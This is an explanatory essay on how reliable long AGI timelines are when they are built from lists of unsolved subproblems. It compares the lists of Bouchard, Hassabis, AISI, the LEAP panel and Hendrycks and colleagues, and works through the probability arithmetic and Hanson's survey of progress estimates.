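# How reliable are long AI timelines built from lists of unsolved subproblems?

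## The argument and its steps

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, given as a date or as a probability of reaching that level by a date. Most published timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some forecasters survey AI researchers, and some extend trends in computing power or test results. Others list the separate abilities they think AGI needs, judge how far off each one is, and combine the judgments. This last kind is a decomposition forecast, and each ability on its list is a subcapability.

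Forecasts that break AGI into unsolved subproblems often give long timelines. The usual reasoning is that AGI needs several abilities machines lack, that researchers have made little progress on each despite decades of work, and that AGI is therefore unlikely to arrive soon.

The length of a timeline also depends on what the forecaster means by AGI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a methods review for the research organization RAND, define it as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. They cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The survey's median for the full automation of labor, a similar-sounding target, was 2116, which is 69 years later.

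### Six unsolved problems

Yarrow Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, is a clear example of the argument. She argues that developers will not reach AGI by scaling up existing models with more data and computing power, and that they must also solve six problems in basic research: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability.

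Hierarchical planning means planning a task whose subtasks have subtasks of their own. Making a sandwich, for example, includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. Continual learning means learning all the time, as people do, whereas today's models stop learning before developers release them. According to Bouchard, learning from video is hard because video, unlike text, doesn't come in neat units. A language model can rank the most likely next words, but a single pixel means nothing by itself, and a scene could continue in too many ways to predict pixel by pixel.

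Her main evidence on data efficiency is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar could not learn the game from scratch by trial and error, so it first imitated 971,000 human games (about 18.5 years of continuous play at ten minutes per game) and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. In an earlier post, *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) assumes a human professional has 23 years of practice, a deliberate overestimate, and still finds that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

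Generalization is the ability to cope with things that the training data represent poorly, such as recognizing a cartoon banana after seeing only photographs of bananas. On reliability, Bouchard quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said in 2023 that unreliability would be the most likely reason if language models disappointed economically, though he did not expect them to. A system that is right 90% of the time may be useless for work where people are right 99.999% of the time, and Bouchard thinks each further gain in reliability is often intractable in practice.

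Bouchard claims that large language models have made "no progress on any of these problems." Readers challenged this at once. One pointed to OpenAI's o3 model, which had reached human-level scores on ARC-AGI-1, a standard set of test puzzles used to compare AI systems. Solvers must spot the pattern in each puzzle from a couple of examples, so success looks like progress on both generalization and data efficiency. Bouchard was unimpressed, partly because o3 had used so much computation, making 1,024 attempts at each task before settling on one answer. The reader replied that an older model such as GPT-3 would probably have failed even with a trillion attempts.

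Bouchard eventually granted that newer systems improve on older ones in a technical sense. She compared this to climbing a tree, which brings a person closer to the Moon but is not a way of getting there. This position is coherent, but it changes the claim from "no progress" to no progress of the kind that leads to AGI, which nobody can check without already knowing what leads to AGI.

Similarly, a reader offered to bet that a 2025 model would produce more realistic video than a 2023 model. Bouchard instead offered to bet that an expert would find language models had made no real progress on learning from video without pixel-level prediction. Both could have won, because her bet was about the method rather than how realistic the video looked.

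She cares about methods because test scores can mislead. In one experiment she cites, image classifiers correctly named objects such as folding chairs 99.6% of the time in ordinary poses, but 67.1% when the objects were rotated into unusual ones. People did equally well with both kinds of pose.

She thinks AGI is very unlikely within the next five to ten years. Beyond that, she says nobody can tell whether it is 30, 60, 90 or 120 years away. She also rejects extrapolating from the slow progress on her six problems, which could suggest that solving any of them will take centuries. She calls this no more sensible than extrapolating from a general impression of rapid progress, because a trend without an explanation doesn't support a prediction in either direction.

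### From a list to a forecast

Arguments of this type have four steps:

1. List the subcapabilities that AGI requires.
2. Claim that each is necessary, so that AGI cannot arrive while any of them is missing.
3. Infer the pace of each from its past.
4. Combine the separate estimates into a date or a probability for AGI.

Bouchard puts most of her effort into the list and offers less support for the claim that AGI requires solving the problems on it. In the earlier post, she asks whether AGI needs to be able to see and simply answers that it does. That follows if AGI is defined as being able to do everything a person can do. It is much less obvious under RAND's definition, since a good deal of economically valuable work happens in text. People also dispute whether AGI needs continual learning.

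Her position on the pace of progress is awkward because she stresses how old the problems are but has ruled out inferring future pace from past pace. In a later post, she advises forecasters to look up how long researchers have worked on the problems. Her own search found papers from the early 1990s on hierarchical reinforcement learning, one proposed route to hierarchical planning. She bases the step from "unsolved for decades" to "unsolved for another ten years" on what she calls "a vague intuition."

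Bouchard combines the six problems in half a sentence, saying that solving all of them in the very near future "seems unlikely." In the earlier post, she puts the probability of AGI before the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. In a footnote added on November 28, 2025, she puts it at significantly less than 1 in 5,000 before the end of 2034. She gives a still lower estimate in a forum comment, much less than 1 in 10,000 within a decade, "largely for the reasons explained" in the post on the six problems.

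These figures are extreme for someone who says the timing of basic science is unpredictable. In another footnote, Bouchard says that nobody knows when learning from video will be solved, and that she does not claim to know that a solution within seven years is extremely unlikely. If nobody knows, the tiny probability for AGI must come at least partly from the other problems, from requiring solutions to all of them together, or from separate considerations such as the electricity that further scaling would need.

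The chance of solving every problem on a list depends heavily on whether the solutions are related. Suppose each of the six problems has a 21.5% chance of being solved within ten years, and suppose they are independent, so that solving one does not make solving another more likely. The chance of solving all six is then 0.215 to the sixth power, or about 1 in 10,000. If instead a single discovery would solve all six and none could be solved without it, the chance of solving all six is 21.5%, the same as for each problem alone. This is more than 2,000 times higher, even though the list and the estimates of pace have not changed. Bouchard does not present her figure as a product of this kind, but other forecasters have explicitly multiplied probabilities, most prominently to reach an estimate of under 1% for AGI by 2043.

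### A similar list with a nearer date

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has a list much like Bouchard's and expects AGI within a few years. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, asked him in January 2025 what was still missing. Hassabis named reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses, and said the models were strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others. He said a system could play Go at champion level, but asked whether one could invent Go or come up with relativity from what Einstein knew. When Kantrowitz next asked about the date, Hassabis said AGI was probably three to five years away.

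Bouchard (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, found this baffling. She added two items from a later podcast to Hassabis's list: continual learning and world models (roughly, an ability to understand and predict how the physical world behaves). These are old problems, and Hassabis did not seem sure he had named them all. What could justify confidence that researchers would solve them so soon?

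Bouchard also pointed to past optimism that had proved wrong, from the hopes of AI's founders in the 1950s to a forecast by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI would take over 90% of coding by September 2025. Writing in December 2025, she said this had not happened even at Anthropic.

Bouchard treats the missing abilities as separate scientific problems, most of them barely begun. Her main objection works only if each one needs its own long research program, and Hassabis thinks instead that most of what AGI needs is already in place. When Kantrowitz (2026) interviewed him again in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Hassabis listed the missing abilities as continual learning, better memory, more efficient use of context (the material a model can take into account at one time) and long-term planning. He guessed that these would take "one or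 two more big breakthroughs," but left open the possibility that scaling up existing ideas would be enough. He was also sure that today's large models would be a key component of AGI. He conceded that nobody had solved continual learning, but he thought DeepMind's game-playing systems had already done some of it in a narrow setting, and that the question was whether those methods would carry over to the real world.

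Hassabis's own dates have moved a good deal while the list stayed much the same. In that January 2026 interview he said five to ten years, which means 2031 to 2036. Part of the change from the year before may come from how he defined AGI, because this time he spelled out a very demanding standard that included Einstein's physics, Mozart's or Picasso's originality, and the physical skill of elite athletes. In May he told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, with 2029 now a possibility (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that by October he was saying two to three years, and notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the same October interview,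 says he still expects AGI to differ from current models in consistent thinking and original ideas, both of which he had found lacking in January 2025.

None of this makes Hassabis right, but the list of unsolved subproblems does not determine a date by itself. Hassabis has given dates from 2028 to 2036 alongside it in interviews, and Bouchard refused to name any date when presenting it in a post. A date has to come from estimates of the pace of progress and a view of how the subproblems are related.

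### Extending a single trend

Other forecasters skip the list and extend one overall measure. Sarma and colleagues cite one from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In December 2025 METR put this at nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, above the exponential trend of earlier models. A forecaster who extends that trend does not need to know whether anyone has solved hierarchical planning. If long tasks require planning, the trend already reflects any progress in planning, along with everything else that helped. But the forecaster has to assume that the trend will continue and that the test tasks represent the work that matters. The trend can also become hard to measure, because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that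 the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them. A list of requirements can at least help forecasters notice an ability that the test tasks leave out.

Ideally, one would choose between these methods by their calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them will happen. There is no such series of events for AGI itself, and Sarma and colleagues consider the lack of resolved forecasts one of the field's main weaknesses.

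Bouchard suggests asking people to forecast each missing ability separately, in addition to AGI as a whole, and guesses that this would lead many or most of them to longer timelines. Longer timelines aren't necessarily more accurate, but the proposal would help here for a reason other than hers, because some of the smaller forecasts would come due sooner and could be scored. Scoring them would require a written test for when, say, continual learning counts as solved. Bouchard distrusts that sort of test, and warns in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* against putting numbers on scientific progress too early. The forecasters would also have to agree on what to forecast. The five items she proposes, drawn from Hassabis, are continual learning, world models, reasoning, hierarchical planning and creative idea generation. Only two of them appear by name among the six she had published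 four weeks before.

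## Choosing the list of required capabilities

Some forecasters choose the required capabilities by asking experts what current AI does badly, while others start from a theory of human intelligence or of how machines ought to learn.

### Asking experts

In October 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a list of limitations that AI systems still had to overcome before they could automate most cognitive labor. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues identified eight in *Understanding AI Trajectories* by reviewing the literature, interviewing experts inside and outside the institute, and holding an internal workshop. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* summarizes them under six headings and lists evidence that would show progress on each.

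One heading is work that is hard to check. Developers can test a model's mathematics or code automatically and reward right answers in training, but a business strategy may take years to succeed or fail. AISI suggests that winning a competition with human judges, such as an essay prize, would be evidence of progress. Long tasks were another weakness. People still did better on work lasting more than a few hours, although the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by METR, was doubling about every seven months. If that continued, models would complete half of month-long software tasks by 2030.

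Models also did badly in messy surroundings. Anthropic put its Claude model in charge of a vending machine, and the business did not turn a profit. AISI would look for better results in such field tests. For reliability, it would look at tests of long reasoning, where small errors build up, and of hallucination, which means stating false things as fact. For adaptability, or learning on the job, it would look for models that adjust their own weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) in real use as well as in laboratory demonstrations. For original insight, the last heading, AISI suggests watching how often AI-generated hypotheses hold up and whether leading journals accept AI-written papers, since AI-written research had mostly recycled existing ideas.

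The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects monthly forecasts from a panel of 339 experts in industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts predicted what share of the expert panel would agree, at the end of 2030, that each item on a list was a serious cognitive limitation of the best AI systems. One of the organizers explained in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* that the list came from the answers panelists most often gave in their own words.

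| Limitation | Median prediction of the share who will agree | Middle half of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |
| Embodiment and robotics | 50% | 30–75% |
| Generalization | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

Metacognition here means knowing what one doesn't know. The percentages are guesses about future opinion and are easy to misread as probabilities. An expert who answers 50% for generalization may be quite sure that the panel will split evenly. The question also didn't cover whether AGI needs any of these abilities. In spring 2026, panelists forecast which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*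 (2026). That question is broader, because something other than a missing ability, such as a shortage of electricity, could block AGI.

Experts have disagreed about such lists for years. Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 of them for *Deep limitations?* (2021) and collected 40 limitations of deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. The experts disagreed about which limitations were fundamental and which would disappear with more work on deep learning. Much of the disagreement came from open scientific questions, including whether deep learning could form abstractions, generalize well and learn to plan.

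The LEAP panelists split similarly. Those who expected few serious limitations in 2030 thought more computing power and data would resolve most of them, while those who expected many often thought AI needed new architectures. Interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also disagreed about whether there was already a fairly clear path to automating AI research, and one thought it would take a "quantum leap."

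### Starting from a theory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and capable in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Its list of required capabilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists built the theory from a century of test results by finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and his colleagues chose ten domains and gave each one 10 points, so a score of 100 means AGI.

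GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 points for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning, and 6 for hearing and speech. It earned 4 each for working memory, vision and retrieving what it knew, 3 for speed, and none for storing new long-term memories. People can grade the tasks by hand, so another grader might get somewhat different totals. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores for only these two models.

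Adding up the points can also hide a serious gap. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the total because strength in one domain can make up for a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, bases his list on his view of how machines should learn. He has long said that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. More recently he has rejected human ability as the target. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that people are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but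 he plays poorly compared with computer programs that are not hard to write.

They propose aiming instead for AI that can learn to beat people at anything important, and measuring how quickly it learns new tasks. For this they recommend self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, and world models, which it can use for planning.

LeCun considers world models central, but Hendrycks and colleagues cover them with a test of whether a model can spot physically implausible video, one of five tests that together count for 4 points out of 100.

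### Two lists side by side

The table below matches AISI's six headings with the closest items in *A Definition of AGI*. The matches are approximate because AISI lists kinds of work, while *A Definition of AGI* lists mental abilities.

| AISI's limitation | Closest item in *A Definition of AGI* | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Work that is hard to check | Writing | 3 of 3 |
| Long tasks | Planning | 1 of 1 |
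| Complex environments | None | |
| Reliability | Avoiding hallucinations | 0 of 4 |
| Adaptability | Storing long-term memories | 0 of 10 |
| Original insight | Fluency in producing ideas and associations | 4 of 6 |
| None | Vision | 4 of 10 |
| None | Hearing and speech | 6 of 10 |
| None | Speed | 3 of 10 |

The lists agree that models need to hallucinate less and learn more from experience, but they conflict over planning. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate planning with a puzzle about fitting three European cities into a 14-day trip when direct flights connect only some of them, and they gave GPT-5 full marks for planning. AISI is concerned with whether models can stay on track for days or weeks and correct their mistakes. A forecaster could therefore count planning as solved or unsolved in 2025, depending on the list.

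Long tasks have also become less of a weakness since AISI wrote. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR found in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks of just over three hours 80% of the time. Three weeks earlier, the best figure was an hour and a half.

Similarly, GPT-5 writes as well as the definition requires of an educated adult, but that standard is far below what it takes to win an essay prize. GPT-5 loses a total of 17 points on vision, hearing and speed, none of which is among AISI's headings.

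### Whether AGI needs every item

An unnecessary item can make a timeline too long, because the forecaster waits for a capability AGI doesn't need. Hendrycks and colleagues make every item necessary by definition, since only a score of 100 counts as AGI. But some of their items have little to do with most of the reasons people care about AGI. They give one point for moving a pointer quickly, for instance by drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds, and another for keeping a musical beat. An AI that failed both could presumably still automate much office work.

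Long-term memory is a harder case because people already work around its absence by putting everything relevant, such as a company's entire code, into the model's context. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions." They say this one is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They therefore test for the underlying human ability, rather than only for tasks that a model might manage by other means.

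AISI is less strict about how a model adapts. It counts larger or better-used context windows, as well as changes to the model's weights, as ways to improve adaptability. Only some of its interviewees thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) measures hallucination with a test that asks for very specific facts and doesn't allow internet access. A lawyer or doctor who needed such a fact would look it up. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a search tool retrieves facts from a database but does not give a system a lasting memory of its own experience. This is a good reason to think search is not enough for a job that depends on months of dealing with the same clients, but a weaker reason to require that a model know obscure facts by heart. To show that a capability is necessary, a forecaster should be able to name work that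 AGI must do and that no system could do without that capability.

### Overlap and the size of the items

Bouchard counts data efficiency and generalization as two separate problems, but François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, combines them in his definition of intelligence. He defines it, in a passage Goldfeder and colleagues quote, as how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalize to the new tasks. A system that generalizes better from each example will usually need fewer examples, so progress on one of Bouchard's problems is likely to be progress on the other.

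GPT-5's scores show how much the items on a list can overlap. Of the 43 points it lost, 10 were in vision and hearing and 6 were in working memory, where it had full marks for text and lost points only on tasks with sounds, images or a mixture. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, and Hiscott think perception is probably also the main remaining problem in reasoning. On a visual IQ test, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text. Better perception might therefore fix most of what is wrong in vision, hearing, working memory and reasoning, which the list counts as four separate domains.

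The abilities may also share an underlying cause. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that many AI capabilities correlate strongly with the computing power used in initial training. Psychologists have long known that people's scores on different mental tests tend to correlate too, and they call the common factor general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the debate about AGI has largely ignored this research.

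Overlap among the items on a list can also support a long timeline, because a shared cause can hold back all of them until someone deals with it. Some of the more pessimistic LEAP panelists called the limitations "intrinsically interlinked" and concluded that solving them would take entirely new architectures.

A single item can also cover two different problems. Hendrycks and colleagues treat long-term memory storage and continual learning as one ability. The blog essay *Continual Learning* separates them. A system with a good external memory can store and retrieve what happened last week, but continual learning also requires it to get better at things as a result. Experts on the LEAP panel thought long-term memory was the least likely of the seven items to be a serious limitation in 2030, and metacognition and continual learning the most likely. Someone who merges the two problems could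 therefore report either that experts are fairly unconcerned about memory or that it is their biggest concern.

The list also has no natural length. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that one standard version of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues arrived at ten domains after excluding six that were physical or sensory. That version of the theory also has more than 80 narrow abilities.

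Suppose a forecaster gives every item a 90% chance of being ready by a certain date and treats the items as independent. With ten items, the chance that all are ready is 35%. With 80 items, it is 0.02%. The forecaster should raise the probabilities when the items become narrower and account for how the items are related. But 90% sounds generous for almost any single item, so forecasters can easily forget to make these adjustments.

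### Missing requirements

Leaving out a requirement can make a timeline too short, even one that puts AGI 50 years away. AISI warns that new bottlenecks may emerge, as its own list illustrates. Field tests like the vending machine tended to reveal weaknesses that researchers had not expected. A list based on what models fail at today will omit problems that appear only once models are good enough to attempt harder work.

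The choice of experts can also leave gaps in the list. AISI mostly interviewed people who expected scaling up language models to be enough for AGI, and its report says that it does not represent the full range of opinion. Researchers who agreed with LeCun would probably have put world models near the top. *A Definition of AGI* has a different gap because it leaves out autonomous agency, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). A model could perhaps score 100 and still be unable to run a vending machine at a profit. The 2026 paper also says that the definition does not make clear whether a model may rely on prompting.

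Nobody knows how many requirements a list is missing, so it is hard to say how much time to add for them. Forecasters also can't assume that missing and unnecessary items will cancel out. A timeline isn't cautious just because its list is long, since a list of 80 abilities can still omit the one that takes longest.

### How the target changes the list

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI," for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. Such systems would need robotics, which a roboticist on the LEAP panel thought would be much harder than many AI researchers believe because there is so little training data. Others pointed to Waymo's driverless cars as evidence that machines can already get around in the physical world.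 Physical skills are also prominent in roboticist Rodney Brooks's 2018 list of seven hard things for AI.

By spring 2026, LEAP was using a definition of AGI that requires no robotics. The system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labor. A system that could do everything at a hundred times the cost of human labor would not count, so affordability is a requirement alongside mental abilities.

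In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers defining AGI as AI that employers would prefer to a person for almost any job. He points out that, under this definition, AGI has not arrived until someone has also built the software that turns a model into a working agent. Widespread automation is a still more distant target. AISI expects it might come considerably later than the technical abilities, because people are often slow to adopt new technology.

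AGI already exists if the list of required capabilities is short enough. The consulting firm Forrester requires only that software can teach itself, collaborate and build tools. At the first of Forrester's four stages, the software may work in one domain under close supervision. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* declared in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met this standard. Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games on which earlier leading models scored about 1%, and had written its own software tools while playing.

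The system forgot what it had learned when the session ended, but Forrester decided that learning within a session was just enough to count as self-learning. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it no credit under long-term memory, where the tests include recalling a conversation from the day before.

People who agree on the target and the list can still disagree about the date. Khoja and Hiscott judged that ordinary research and engineering would probably recover nearly all the points GPT-5 had lost. They thought only continual learning needed a breakthrough, roughly on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

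*Continual Learning* starts from the same scores and concludes that nobody can know when AGI will arrive, because the memory score has stayed at zero, leaving no trend to extend. The zero alone cannot show how close researchers are to a solution, because a test that gives no credit for workarounds would produce the same score whether they needed one more good idea or did not know how to begin.

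## Estimating each capability's pace from its past

A forecaster with a list of required capabilities still has to judge how long each one will take. The simplest method is to ask how far researchers have come, how many years that took, and how long the rest would take at the same speed. Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, asked specialists in a range of subfields these questions and concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

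### Hanson's survey

At a 2012 conference on uncertainty in AI, the demonstration that most impressed Hanson was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true and thought 7.9% described something important in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that his own specialty, the use of probability in AI, had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability in 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. He reasoned that if this pace was typical and continued, reaching human level would probably take another hundred years or more, and possibly many centuries.

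He kept asking experts he met at talks and workshops until 2017, and about 15 people answered in all. He asked about each subfield as people had defined it 20 years earlier, because in hindsight anyone can find an area that did well.

| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Share of the way covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
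| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language | 20% | No answer |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower |
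| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | No answer |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
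| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer |

The research group AI Impacts summarized these answers in *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, which says that only one person saw acceleration, although its table lists four. Three of those four spoke to Hanson in 2015 or 2016 and said the speed-up was recent, which fits the spread of deep learning in those years. Hanson had drawn his conclusion in 2012, before any of the three told him this.

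### What a constant pace assumes

If researchers covered a fraction *f* of the distance to a capability in *D* years and keep the same pace, the rest will take *D*(1 − *f*)/*f* years. For example, an estimate of 5% progress in 20 years implies another 20 × 0.95/0.05 = 380 years.

If the pace instead starts at that same average but doubles every *d* years, the time remaining is *d* × log₂(1 + 0.693*R*/*d*), where *R* is the time remaining at a constant pace. The table shows the result in years.

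| Share covered in 20 years | Constant pace | Pace doubles every 20 years | Every 5 years | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 122 | 41 | 19 |
| 5% | 380 | 76 | 29 | 14 |
| 10% | 180 | 57 | 23 | 12 |
| 20% | 80 | 38 | 18 | 10 |

Answering 1% instead of 10% to Hanson's main question adds 1,800 years to the estimated timeline if the pace is constant, but less than 20 if the pace doubles every five years. His follow-up question about acceleration therefore matters much more, but only nine people answered it.

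The shorter figures do require a lot of acceleration. If 5% took 20 years and the pace doubles every five years, progress at the end is more than 50 times as fast as at the start, or more than 130 times as fast if the pace doubles every two years.

### A larger survey with a different answer

In 2016 AI Impacts similarly asked machine learning researchers how far their area had come since they started working in it. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the constant-pace formula to both sets of answers, counting from 2020.

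| Group | Number of answers | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, 10 or more years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |

Hanson had asked only people with at least 20 years' experience, which accounts for part of the difference. AI Impacts offers two explanations for why veterans give answers implying longer waits. Most of the progress may be recent, so that veterans' averages include slow years that newcomers' averages don't. In 2016, 67% of respondents said progress in their area was accelerating, which supports this explanation. Alternatively, newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. The two explanations have opposite implications for which group a forecaster should trust, and eight veterans are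 too few to show which is right.

The calculation also assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. A few subfields might be enough, or AI might need subfields that don't exist yet. The samples also differ, because the 2016 survey covered only machine learning researchers and so included nobody from knowledge representation or analogical reasoning.

People who named all of machine learning as their area gave answers implying a median of 32 years to reach human level, compared with 44 years for people who named a narrower area. This is odd, because machine learning as a whole should not reach human level before its parts do.

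When respondents to the same survey directly estimated the year with a 50% chance of human-level AI, their median answer was 2056, the same year the formula gives. This match is weaker evidence for the formula than it appears, because the same people answered both questions and other wordings of the direct question produced different dates.

### How the subfields have fared

Hanson's respondents described past progress, and not all of them endorsed his extrapolation from it, but people can now check its predictions. If analogical reasoning had kept moving 5% of the way to human level every 20 years, it would have been 8.5% of the way there in 2026. Language would have been at 33% based on Cardie's estimate and 15% based on Kautz's.

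Both figures for language are badly wrong. In 2025, Hendrycks and his colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing. It still made things up, but it could parse, translate and summarize text, which people in the 1990s saw as the core of the field.

Analogical reasoning has also improved much faster than the extrapolation implies. Mitchell is known for letter-string puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to?" By the early 2020s, language models could solve most of these. OpenAI's o3 later matched people on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which require a similar skill. These results don't prove that models draw analogies as flexibly as people do, but 8.5% is not a believable summary of their progress.

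Robotic grasping is the example that best supports Hanson. Dollar's answer implies that grasping would be less than 2% of the way to human level by 2026. That is probably too low, but robots have improved less than language models. The LEAP panel still expected robotics to be among the most widely recognized limitations of AI in 2030.

How much progress there has been in Husfeldt's subfield depends on which kind of explanation he meant. Chatbots routinely produce explanations that a person can follow, but there has been much less progress toward accurate accounts of how a system reached its own decision, because a model's stated reasons need not match the computation that produced its answer.

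Other answers are impossible to score. Faltings said that 20 years earlier machines had already passed human level at constraint satisfaction (finding values that obey a set of rules, as when making a timetable). Kautz said they had been at human level 20 years earlier and had since gone beyond it. Rossi, who worked on constraint reasoning, said her field had come 10% of the way. They must have had different endpoints in mind. Meese studies how people see, so his 5% may describe how much scientists understand about human vision rather than progress in AI.

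Even with a fixed endpoint, an estimate of how far AI has come depends on how progress is measured. Suppose AI could once complete tasks that take a person one minute, can now complete hour-long tasks, and needs to complete tasks that take a working month of 167 hours. It has come 0.6% of the way measured in hours, but 44% measured in doublings of task length. Neither figure is the true one, and a researcher who estimates 5% has probably not chosen between the two measures.

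Doublings in task length aren't necessarily equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

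### Calendar years and research effort

Bouchard's advice to look up how long researchers have worked on a problem is reasonable up to a point, because a problem that has gone unsolved for decades is probably harder than one people noticed last year. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for the chance of something that has never happened, gives a rough idea of how much this should count. Under this rule, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts after *n* failures is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). Hierarchical reinforcement learning dates from the early 1990s, so if each of the last 35 years counts as a failed attempt at hierarchical planning, the chance of a solution within ten years is 22%.

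This calculation treats 1995 and 2025 as equal attempts at the problem. If research effort had instead doubled every five years, the next five years would contain as much work as the previous 35. Applying the same rule to units of work would then give about a 50% chance of a solution within five years. The rule uses no information about the problem itself, and it will mislead if most of the new effort goes into a dead end or into something else. But a forecaster who measures a problem's age in years is assuming that every year brings equal effort, which is usually less realistic.

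Computing power is easier to measure. The amount available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the 20 years before Hanson's survey. If each further 5% of the distance requires another thousandfold increase, the remaining 95% requires 19 of them, or a factor of 10⁵⁷. All the sunlight that has ever reached Earth could not power that much conventional computation.

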